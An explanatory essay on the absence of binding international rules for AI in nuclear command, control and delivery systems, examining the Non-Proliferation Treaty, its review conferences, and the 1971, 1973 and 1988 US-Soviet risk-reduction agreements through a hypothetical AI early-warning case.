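# Why no international agreement governs AI in nuclear weapon systems: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the OECD and UNESCO texts on AI, and the declarations since

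## How AI enters nuclear weapon systems, and what makes an international rule binding

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and some of them are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to the systems around those weapons. No binding agreement deals with the use of AI in nuclear weapon systems, although a binding treaty limits the spread of nuclear weapons, governments have agreed on principles for civilian AI, and dozens of states have endorsed declarations on military AI.

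The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five of the nine nuclear-armed states as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France), but not India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), a paper by three researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that governments had discussed AI in nuclear forces only as part of wider talks on AI or on nuclear weapons. Those talks centred on keeping a human in charge of the decision to launch, but software can also shape what happens well before that decision and after it.

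### Automation, machine learning and language models

Computers have helped watch for missile attacks for decades. In older automation, engineers write the rules themselves, such as raising an alarm when a sensor registers a heat source of a certain strength moving in a certain way. Such systems can raise serious false alarms. In September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes Oko as partially automated and attributes the report to a malfunction.

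A machine-learning program derives its rules from examples instead of having a person write them, and it tends to be reliable only in situations that resemble those examples. States test missiles often enough to build up recordings of launches, but there have been few nuclear crises, so a program meant to recognize one has little to learn from. Su and colleagues report that this is a common worry among specialists. They also raise the "black box" problem, the difficulty of tracing how a model got from its input to its conclusion.

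Large language models learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply. They can summarize intelligence or draft a list of options, and they are tempting for these tasks because crisis data is scarce. According to the same SIPRI study, several experiments and war games found that such models can push a simulated crisis towards escalation or nuclear use.

Officials often call all of this "AI", which makes claims about its use hard to compare. The American Minuteman III missile steers itself with a sophisticated navigation system, but it does not learn or adapt as an AI system does (Saalman 2026, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*).

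### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control means the people, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders. Official texts call it nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Its layout differs from state to state and much of it is secret, but all nuclear-armed states follow roughly the same steps.

The first stage at which AI can enter a nuclear weapon system is detection. Early-warning satellites look for the heat of rocket engines, and radars later pick up the missile in flight. According to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, American systems do this semi-automatically, and human operators interpret the result. Machine learning could make these systems better at distinguishing missiles from other things that are hot or moving. Agahi describes software that the defence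 company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or recognize from odd readings that a sensor is failing.

Saalman cites reports that China's Air Force Early Warning Academy has worked on AI to predict the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, weapons that manoeuvre on their way to the target. A state-owned Chinese missile manufacturer began work on deep learning for target recognition as early as 2015. This is evidence of research, but it does not establish that China's nuclear warning system now uses such software.

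When sensors indicate a launch, somebody has to assess whether it is an attack, a test, a rocket carrying a satellite, or a fault in the equipment. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* counts faster processing of warning data among the potentially stabilizing uses of AI, because it could give leaders more time to think.

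That benefit depends on whether the leader can judge how reliable the assessment is. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* quotes a 2025 warning from Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, that merging many sources into one picture "may create false confidence in the information" that leaders rely on. Agahi writes that software may be good at spotting a launch but still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether the launch is a threat.

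If the assessment points to an attack, staff prepare options for the leader. Decision-support software helps with this by sorting information or suggesting courses of action to a human who decides. It could match weapons to targets, revise a plan when a target moves, or estimate the consequences of waiting. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also spoke of bridging the gap towards adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that much of the adoption was still to come.

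Sources disagree about how far it has gone since then. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, holds that AI is already moving into intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. SIPRI is more reserved in *World nuclear forces*, a survey with estimates for January 2026. It says machine learning clearly contributes to many command systems, but assumes that its main role is in support functions such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, rather than in targeting or crisis decision support. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, likewise see nuclear uses "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The more reserved reading fits the public evidence better, since the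 Nuclear Threat Initiative's examples of AI in action come from conventional wars, in Ukraine and Iran. But SIPRI's assumption concerns secret systems, so outsiders cannot confirm it.

The next step is the decision to use nuclear weapons, which only the president can authorize in the United States and only a Political Council under the prime minister can authorize in India. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. The Trump administration published no new review in 2025 and, as of Saalman's survey in February 2026, had not explicitly overturned the promise. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand the launch decision to a machine, now or later. That may well be right, but the value of a promise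 of human control also depends on which of the earlier steps it covers.

Once the leader has decided, the order must reach the crews in a form they can authenticate, possibly while an enemy is jamming or destroying the links. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* reports that US Air Force and Space Force officials think AI could help orders get through quickly and securely. The same officials insist that a machine alone will never decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Saalman lists radio receivers, aircrew terminals and the president's conferencing system among the places where the US Air Force sees potential for AI. The firmest public statement about present use comes from Scharre and Depp, who write that work on AI has continued in the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.

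The last step is delivery by missile, aircraft or submarine. Public sources offer many examples of AI here but little detail. Saalman finds indications that the American B-52H bomber uses AI for maintenance, intelligence-gathering and communications, but no explicit mention of AI in the sources on the Trident II submarine missile. China's H-6N and H-20 bombers "may have" automated decision aids. India's nuclear-capable Rafale fighters include a processor that handles airborne images up to 100 times faster than earlier models, and an Indian defence laboratory uses AI to streamline production of the Agni missiles. None of these examples is a nuclear weapon that chooses its own target. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* lists what a fully autonomous delivery vehicle would need, including obstacle detection, target identification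 and navigation without satellite signals, and judges such weapons highly risky. It advises against automated retaliatory launch in similar terms.

Outside the launch process, the laboratories that maintain the American nuclear stockpile use AI for design, simulation and inspection. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees opportunities in planning and predictive maintenance, and wants to preserve human judgment in critical decisions. A rule that banned AI from everything nuclear would also ban a program that predicts when a pump will fail, so a useful rule has to specify which uses it covers.

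### Conventional systems that threaten nuclear forces

AI used outside the nuclear forces can also affect nuclear risk. A state's deterrent rests largely on its second-strike capability, which is its ability to retaliate with the weapons that survive an attack. Mobile launchers and submarines provide this because they are hard to find. AI could help an adversary find them by searching satellite images for launchers or detecting a submarine's trace in noisy sensor data, and it could guide the conventional missiles that strike them. Su and colleagues, in the March 2025 paper, warn that this combination could make nuclear forces less likely to survive and so encourage a state to use its weapons early in a crisis.

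States already plan for this. A 2018 study from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which Saalman summarizes, described Chinese and Russian concern that American technology for tracking mobile launchers would threaten their ability to retaliate. It argued that AI could do harm just by weakening confidence in that ability. A 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, also described advances in AI and sensors as a threat to US missile submarines, and suggested exploring missiles on road vehicles as a supplement.

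SIPRI (2025) adds that military AI outside nuclear systems can shorten the time for decisions and bias a leader towards acting. A rule that covered only nuclear command and control would leave out a drone that searches for nuclear submarines, even though the drone might unsettle an adversary more than new software in a command post would.

### What each kind of instrument obliges a state to do

"Instrument" is the general word for an agreed international text. Some instruments are binding, meaning that they create a legal duty for the states that accept them. The verbs are a better guide to whether a text is binding than its title, since a binding text may be called a convention, a protocol or simply an agreement. Binding texts usually state what parties "shall" do or "undertake" to do, and non-binding texts what states "should" do.

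A state normally joins a treaty by signing it and then ratifying it, which is the formal act of consent. Once the treaty enters into force, it is binding, and the state must carry it out in good faith. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out this principle and also provides that a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. If a party violates a treaty, the others can demand that it stop and, after a serious breach, may suspend their own obligations. Many arms treaties also allow a party to withdraw after giving notice. A treaty can be binding even if it includes no means of detecting violations.

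A recommendation is advice from an international organization to its members. They have no legal duty to follow it, though they may have procedural duties. The constitution of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, requires members to submit its recommendations to their competent national authorities and to report on what they have done. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy market economies, can adopt decisions that bind its members as well as non-binding recommendations.

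Political declarations are statements by governments of what they intend to do or think is right. They range from a sentence agreed by two presidents to the documents of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held since 2023. A state that endorses a declaration is politically expected to follow it, and others can criticize the state if it doesn't. But the state can change its mind without breaking the law, and usually without telling anyone. This lack of legal force also makes declarations appealing, because governments can agree on them in months and without parliamentary approval.

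Under the UN Charter, the United Nations General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, can only make recommendations to states on their conduct. Its binding powers concern internal business such as the budget, so even a state that votes for a resolution on state conduct acquires no legal duty from it. Resolutions do record which states support a position, and over many years they can help to show that states have come to accept a rule as law. The Security Council can bind all members, but each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto there.

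### Four questions and a test case

Four questions clarify what an instrument does about AI in nuclear weapon systems. The first is whether the text covers the subject, either by naming it or through a general rule broad enough to include it. The second is whether it addresses all states, only its parties, or companies, and how many of the nine nuclear-armed states are among them. The third is what it requires, whether as a legal duty or a political expectation, and whether the wording is precise enough for others to recognize a breach. The fourth is what it provides for verification, the means by which others can find out whether a state keeps its commitment. Inspectors may check, governments may report on themselves, or there may be no provision at all.

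A single hypothetical case makes the answers easier to compare. A nuclear-armed state connects an AI system to its early-warning satellites and radars. The system combines their data, estimates how likely it is that an attack is under way, and presents the estimate to the leader who decides whether to launch. It cannot fire anything, and the leader is free to disregard it. But an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, and part of that time has passed before the estimate appears. The leader also has little other information to check the estimate against. The state has told nobody that the system exists.

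## The Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, is the most widely accepted binding agreement on nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. The United Nations counts 191 parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states. The treaty limits which states may have nuclear weapons but barely regulates how those states run their arsenals.

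### The bargain

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which limits the group to the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other parties give up nuclear weapons. In return, they may use nuclear technology for civilian purposes, and every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, promises to negotiate on disarmament.

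The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes the full text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states agree not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever". They also agree not to help, encourage or induce a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states agree not to receive nuclear weapons or control over them, not to make or acquire them, and not to seek help in making them.

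In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, the legal scholar Hood (2025) traces the word "control" in these articles to a dispute over American weapons in Europe. The negotiators were not using it to refer to command systems. The NATO allies wanted to keep the American weapons on their territory and share in planning for them, while the Soviet Union opposed any joint ownership or command. A British delegate argued that proliferation meant a state or group of states gaining the ability to fire nuclear weapons without a nuclear-weapon state's decision. Washington and Moscow agreed on the present wording in bilateral talks in 1966 and 1967, and the Americans deliberately drafted it loosely enough to accommodate the NATO arrangements. Hood concludes that nobody can tell from the text whether an ally that takes part in nuclear planning has "control".

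That argument has always been about which states have a say over a weapon. A government that installs software in its own command post has transferred nothing to another state. Nothing in the drafting history that Hood describes supports reading "any recipient whatsoever" to include a machine. Under that reading, a president who delegated the launch decision to a computer would breach Article I, but it would not cover the test case, in which the leader keeps the decision.

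Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections of their nuclear material. Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to exchange equipment and information for it. Article VI commits every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on "effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to achieve nuclear disarmament. The same commitment applies to negotiations on a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would also cover conventional forces. The remaining articles deal with matters such as regional treaties, amendments and withdrawal.

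No article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty regulates alert levels, early warning, who may order a launch or the equipment used to advise that person. Computers were already a known technology for processing American radar warnings when diplomats drafted the treaty. But the talks were about keeping more states from getting nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union addressed the risk of accidental war separately, in 1971.

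### What the inspectors check

The inspections under Article III are the treaty's only means of verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out these inspections, officially called safeguards. Their "exclusive purpose" under the treaty is to verify that a state is not diverting nuclear energy from peaceful uses to weapons. They apply to all uranium, plutonium and similar material in the state's peaceful nuclear activities, wherever it is.

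A government declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. IAEA inspectors compare the declared quantities with what they find, seal containers and install cameras. According to a tutorial by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), they return regularly to check the seals and collect the recordings, and some equipment transmits data to the agency remotely. The agency then weighs the declarations against inspection results and other information before drawing a conclusion about the state, as the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* explains.

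Many states also accept an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared activities. For 31 states that had a full safeguards agreement but no such protocol, the agency could conclude only that declared material had stayed in peaceful use in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Three other non-nuclear-weapon states had not yet brought the required agreement into force, so the agency could draw no conclusion about them.

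The treaty does not require the nuclear-weapon states to accept any of this. According to the IAEA's *Legally bound*, each of the five has instead volunteered a list of facilities, and the agency may choose which of them to inspect. They did so partly to reassure other countries that inspections would not put those countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The American offer excludes facilities whose activities have "direct national security significance", according to the agreement's text as quoted by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The British offer covers the civil fuel cycle, but the UK can withdraw facilities or material for reasons of national security, according to *Voluntary Offer Agreement* from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

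An early-warning centre in one of these states therefore falls outside safeguards for two reasons. It is a military site in a country that does not have to admit inspectors, and it contains no nuclear material for them to measure. The second would still apply if the five gave up their exemption. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that nuclear verification has centred on tracking nuclear materials and delivery vehicles, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. A state could quickly replace the program that assesses its radar data, and cameras and seals would not detect the change.

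### States outside the treaty, and breaches within it

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. They cannot join as nuclear-weapon states because they do not meet the 1967 cut-off, and to join as non-nuclear-weapon states they would have to give up their arsenals. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament initiative, the IAEA inspects sites in all three countries, but only those that their governments have declared for that purpose.

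North Korea's status is less clear. Article X allows a party to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its "supreme interests", but it must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and an explanation. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 1993, and suspended it one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it ended the suspension and declared that only one day of the notice period remained. Some governments hold that it never validly left. The parties have avoided a formal decision, and the UN still counts North Korea among the treaty's 191 parties. In practice, the treaty restrains at most five of the nine nuclear-armed states.

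A party that breaks the rules faces no automatic penalty. The US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* (2020) explains that the IAEA's Board of Governors can report a breach of safeguards to the Security Council, which has the power to impose sanctions. The Council may do nothing, and any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto action against itself or an ally. The Board has reported Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria, according to the NTI tutorial. The Council imposed sanctions on North Korea from 2006, but the country then tested five more nuclear bombs.

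The parties have never amended the treaty, and amending it to cover AI would be harder than writing a new one. Under Article VIII any party can propose an amendment, and a third of the parties can demand a conference to consider it. An amendment passes only if a majority of all parties vote for it, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA's 35-member board at the time. It takes effect only after the same combination of states has ratified it, and then only for those that have ratified. One unwilling nuclear-weapon state could therefore block an amendment, and India, Pakistan and Israel would not be bound by it in any case.

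### The test case under the treaty

Articles I to III are precise enough for other governments to recognize a breach, but they do not prohibit China or the United States from connecting an AI warning system to a satellite network. Doing so does not give anyone a nuclear weapon or control over one, help another country build one, or move nuclear material. The state need not tell the other parties that the system exists, and no inspector has a right to look for it.

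The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not bind India, Pakistan or Israel, so it does not restrict their use of AI in nuclear weapon systems. Other governments can argue that North Korea's whole arsenal is illegal, which is a much broader objection than one to its software.

By contrast, a non-nuclear-weapon state that secretly enriched uranium for a bomb would breach a clear legal duty. Inspectors would have some chance of finding out, and the case could go to the Security Council. The treaty combines a binding rule with working verification, which none of the texts on military AI does, but it addresses the spread of nuclear weapons rather than the use of AI in them.

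### Article VI and the arms race

Some of the treaty's vaguer language might still cover AI. The most ambitious argument relies on Article VI, which obliges all parties to negotiate on "effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race. If AI made a state's missiles and submarines easier to find, that state might respond by building more weapons, which would be a nuclear arms race. Limits on military AI could then count as effective measures. *Analysing effective measures* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, notes that the treaty does not define the phrase.

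Brazil came close to making this argument at a treaty meeting in 2025, when it warned that AI in nuclear command and control, together with weapons in space, could fuel "qualitative and quantitative expansions of existing arsenals" (quoted in Alvira 2025, *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*). The Arms Control Association said in the July 2026 speech on human control that a qualitative nuclear arms race was already under way.

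The strength of the argument depends on what Article VI requires, and lawyers have disagreed about that for decades. The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) records the International Court of Justice's unanimous finding that states must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and "bring [them] to a conclusion". The finding was part of an advisory opinion, which does not bind states.

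*Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007) rejects the court's reading. It points out that nobody had asked the judges about Article VI, and that the drafters could easily have written that states must conclude negotiations if they had meant it. The drafting history favours this view. India and the United Arab Republic (now Egypt) wanted the treaty to require specific disarmament steps. Mexico proposed a duty to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards a list of particular goals. The United States and the Soviet Union kept Mexico's phrase and dropped the list. The American negotiator Gerard Smith later explained that Article VI "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement".

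Hood thinks the two readings differ less than they seem to. In a 1969 case the same court held that negotiations in good faith must be "meaningful", so a party may not insist on its own position without considering any change to it. States that negotiated in this way would make progress over time. Hood also argues that Russia's transfer of nuclear weapons to Belarus in 2023 can count as a violation of Article VI, because it was a step away from disarmament. By the same logic, a state might violate the article if it used AI to give its nuclear weapons a larger role.

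This is a serious argument about the duty to negotiate, but it does not produce a rule about AI. Even on Hood's reading, Article VI obliges states to negotiate and to move towards disarmament, but leaves them to agree on the measures. Until they do, the article sets no limit on AI. The test case also fits Article VI poorly, because a warning system adds no warheads and its owner could plausibly argue that it makes a false alarm less likely. Article VI is more relevant to AI that searches for an opponent's submarines, because such AI could well lead the opponent to build more missiles.

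Enforcement is weak in either case. The Lieber Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Part II* (2026) recounts that the five nuclear-weapon states reaffirmed their commitment to Article VI in January 2022. But by early 2026, no agreed limits on American and Russian arsenals remained. Kimball writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) that none of the five can credibly claim to be complying. The Marshall Islands sued the United Kingdom over disarmament in 2014, but the International Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2016 without ruling on the substance because it found no legal dispute between the two countries.

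### Article I and help from an AI model

Article I might apply to AI in a narrower case. It forbids the five nuclear-weapon states from assisting a non-nuclear-weapon state "in any way" to make or acquire nuclear weapons. If an AI model from one of the five helped such a state to do so, that might count as assistance.

The treaty does not define the term. The 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons has similar wording, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on assistance, encouragement, or inducement* interprets it as covering technical help such as expert information, but not remote or incidental contributions. None of the five nuclear-weapon states accepts the 2017 treaty, so this interpretation is only a guide. It suggests that a government laboratory would very probably breach Article I if it knowingly supplied a specialized model to another country's weapons programme.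 Providing a general-purpose chatbot that one of its many users happened to consult for such work is much further from what the drafters had in mind.

Companies also make most of the leading models, whereas Article I binds states. International law normally attributes a private firm's conduct to a state only if the firm acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A lawyer could argue that a government that knew of a firm's help and let it continue was also assisting. The treaty's text does not settle this, and no court has ruled on it.

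Another gap is that Article I applies only to the five nuclear-weapon states, so it does not cover a developer elsewhere, even a state-owned one. Article III's export rule binds all parties, but it covers only nuclear material and equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, which excludes a general AI model. Article IV, by contrast, gives all parties a right to share in scientific and technological information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

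The treaty is clearer about the state that receives the help. Article II bars a non-nuclear-weapon state from making nuclear weapons at all, so a state that made them with the help of an AI model would be in breach, whoever had built the model. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on seeking or receiving assistance* notes that the state's duty not to seek or receive assistance applies only to manufacture.

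Because of the treaty's 1967 cut-off, India, Pakistan and Israel count as non-nuclear-weapon states, although all three have nuclear weapons. If the United States supplied one of them with AI software for early warning, critics could accuse it of breaching Article I. This is the closest Article I comes to the test case. But the article bans helping such states to make, acquire or gain control over nuclear weapons, and software that detects an attack on an existing arsenal does none of these. The ban on assistance applies to some ways in which AI could spread nuclear weapons, but it does not restrict a state's own use of AI.

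### How the review conferences work

Article VIII provides for a conference every five years, where the parties review how the treaty is working and can discuss what its text leaves out. Preparatory committees meet in the three years before each conference. The conference lasts four weeks in New York. Three main committees deal with disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, and the president turns their reports into a draft final document.

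The parties adopt that document by consensus, meaning that no party objects. The treaty does not require consensus for reviews, but governments have kept to it in practice. MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from a defence institute in New Delhi, observes that consensus in effect gives every state a veto. A single government can block a whole document over one paragraph, including the parts on which the others agree. The table shows how often the parties have reached consensus.

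| Conference | Parties | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 91 | Final declaration |
| 1980 | 109 | None, amid Cold War tension and disputes over disarmament |
| 1985 | 131 | Final declaration |
| 1990 | 140 | None, after disputes over disarmament and a test ban |
| 1995 | 178 | Indefinite extension and related decisions, but no agreed review of the treaty |
| 2000 | 187 | Final document with 13 disarmament steps |
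| 2005 | 188 | None, after disputes over earlier commitments |
| 2010 | 189 | Final document with 64 actions |
| 2015 | 190 | None, after a dispute over a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | 191 | None, after Russia objected to wording during its war in Ukraine |

The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and at the 1995 conference the parties agreed to extend it indefinitely. They also adopted disarmament principles, a stronger review process and a call for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. After the extension, the non-nuclear-weapon states could no longer bargain by threatening to let the treaty lapse.

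In 2000 the parties agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament. As listed in the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national and international policies, they include making disarmament irreversible, reporting regularly and improving verification. Another step was to lower the operational status of nuclear weapons, meaning how quickly a state can fire them. The parties also agreed to preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between Washington and Moscow. The United States withdrew from that treaty two years later without breaking the NPT, which illustrates how little legal force agreements like this one have.

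The 2010 action plan came closest to the subject of AI. Its fifth action called on the nuclear-weapon states to be more transparent and to reduce the risk of accidental use of nuclear weapons. An AI system that interprets early-warning data could raise or lower that risk, but the action does not require a state to test such a system, disclose it or keep a human in charge of it.

Review conference outcomes can nevertheless have some legal effect. The UN's International Law Commission considers that a decision by a treaty's parties, whatever its form, can serve as an agreed interpretation of the text. Hood's example is the 1985 final declaration, which spoke of preventing proliferation "under any circumstances". In Hood's view, this confirmed that Articles I and II apply in wartime, which the United States had denied. Even *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear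 Weapons*, which denies that the 2000 conference interpreted the treaty, accepts that a conference could in theory do so. The parties could thus agree, without amending the treaty, that effective measures under Article VI include limits on AI in nuclear command and control, but only if all five nuclear-weapon states consented.

### AI as a question of risk reduction

The more modest course is to treat AI as one of several dangers that the nuclear-weapon states should reduce, and AI entered the review process in this way. The draft final document of 2022 called for "regular dialogue" on what emerging technologies mean for nuclear risks, according to Schiff and Ashtakala (2026), in *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*. The draft was not adopted because Russia objected. Britain, France and the United States also promised human control over the use of nuclear weapons in a working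 paper that year.

Non-nuclear-weapon states pressed harder at the preparatory meeting of April and May 2025, in statements that Alvira collects. The African Group expressed deep concern about any attempt to use AI in managing nuclear weapons and called for "full and meaningful human control" of the weapons until states eliminate them. South Korea wanted the 2026 conference to call on all nuclear-weapon states to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear-weapon states that Sweden launched in 2019, submitted the first working paper in the treaty's history devoted to emerging technologies. In it, the group called for more dialogue and transparency and considered how the same technologies could help with verification.

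South Korea's wording would matter for the test case because it covers the information that goes into a decision, and the AI system's estimate of whether an attack is under way is surely critical to informing the leader. But what the commitment would require is uncertain. Su and colleagues find that states broadly agree on keeping human control but have not defined which actions must remain under it. One government might require a person to examine the raw sensor data, while another might only require a person to read the estimate.

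The nuclear-weapon states have been reluctant to discuss their command systems in this setting because, according to Alvira, they regard the subject as a matter of national security. Some outside experts also advise against it. Lindsay Rand of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, argued in 2024 that raising AI in official nuclear talks could be unproductive and might weaken support for other ways of reducing nuclear risk. The review process gives some grounds for that fear. *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, 2025) reports that in 2025 the parties could not agree even on reforms to their own meetings, after disputes among nuclear-weapon states, including China, emerged on the last day.

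Alvira would start with less sensitive uses of AI, above all in safeguards, and hopes that cooperation there could make broader talks easier. Schiff and Ashtakala also propose a technical dialogue on what AI could do for verification. The IAEA already uses machine learning to analyse open-source information and process large data sets. Such a dialogue would be useful in itself, and it has a better chance of winning consensus. But a government can welcome AI that helps inspectors examine other countries' reactors without conceding anything about AI in its own command posts. The 2026 review conference, the third in a row to fail, left the use of AI in nuclear weapon systems unaddressed, according to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

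## Other binding rules, 1971 to 2026: accident agreements, arms limits, the laws of war and the nuclear ban

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on accidental nuclear war on 30 September 1971. It comes closer to the test case than anything in the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it deals directly with missile warning systems.

### The accident agreements of 1971 and 1973

The 1971 agreement grew out of the first talks on limiting strategic weapons. The Soviets wanted safeguards against unauthorized launches, and the Americans proposed that each country report unexplained nuclear incidents and any interference with its warning or command systems, as Alberque, Pomper and colleagues recount in *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026).

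Both ideas went into the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971). Under Article 1, each country undertakes to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its arrangements against the accidental or unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons. Article 2 requires them to tell each other at once about an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Article 3 requires the same when warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, if that could create a risk of nuclear war. Article 4 requires each country to give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its territory in the other's direction.

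Article 1 may cover AI in a warning centre, but only if "accidental" is read loosely. A leader who orders a launch because software wrongly reports an attack has authorized and intended that launch, so it is accidental only in the sense that it rests on a mistake. The loose reading may be right, since the US State Department's account of the agreement included misinterpreted incidents among the dangers behind it. Even so, another government could hardly prove a breach, because each country judges for itself which safeguards are necessary.

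Article 3 fits the test case better. If the AI system flagged something ambiguous and the state was the United States or Russia, it would have to notify the other. A call to the other capital is also one of the few ways to check the system's estimate in the time available. The difficulty is the word "unidentified". Older systems left an operator with an unexplained signal, but a program that labels the same signal a missile and gives a probability may persuade the staff that they have identified it. The article would then not apply, even if the label was wrong. The agreement also does not require either country to disclose how its warning system works, and it provides for no inspections.

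Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a broader and vaguer agreement in June 1973. The *Agreement on the prevention of nuclear war* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1974) commits both countries to act so as to "exclude the outbreak of nuclear war" between them, or between either of them and another country. If relations appear to involve a risk of nuclear conflict, Article IV requires them to "immediately enter into urgent consultations" and make every effort to avert it. That could help in a crisis that builds over days, but it is less useful after a sudden alarm, because the article does not require consultations before retaliation and Article VI leaves the right of self-defence untouched.

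Neither agreement has an end date. *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*, from Harvard University's Russia Matters project, listed the 1971 agreement as in force in January 2020 and the 1973 agreement as still in force. In May 2026, Alberque and colleagues described the duties under the 1971 agreement in the present tense.

France and the United Kingdom made similar accident agreements with Moscow in 1976 and 1977, without the requirement to announce missile launches. India and Pakistan followed in 2007. Their *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons* (India's Ministry of External Affairs) requires each country to report a nuclear weapon accident that could cause fallout or war, but has no clause on warning systems. It repeats the phrase "as it deems necessary". The agreement runs for five years at a time, and Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign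 Affairs announced an extension to 2022 in *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017).

In March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace. According to Alberque and colleagues, India did not use its hotlines and acknowledged the launch 48 hours later at a press conference. The missile had no nuclear warhead, so the 2007 agreement did not clearly require a report. But Pakistani officers had to work out for themselves what was coming, a situation accident agreements are supposed to prevent.

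Six of the nine nuclear-armed states have made an accident agreement with at least one rival. China, Israel and North Korea have made none.

### Launch notices and a warning centre that never opened

A US-Soviet agreement of 1988 provides independent information that can help a leader judge an AI system's estimate. It requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. If the system reports a missile that Russia announced the day before, coming from the area Russia named, the staff have good reason to think it is a test.

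This agreement has lasted. The State Department confirmed in April 2025 that it did not depend on any other treaty, and Russia notified Washington before it fired its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in November 2024. The agreement does not cover other countries' rockets, such as the Norwegian research rocket that Russian officers mistook for an American submarine-launched missile in 1995.

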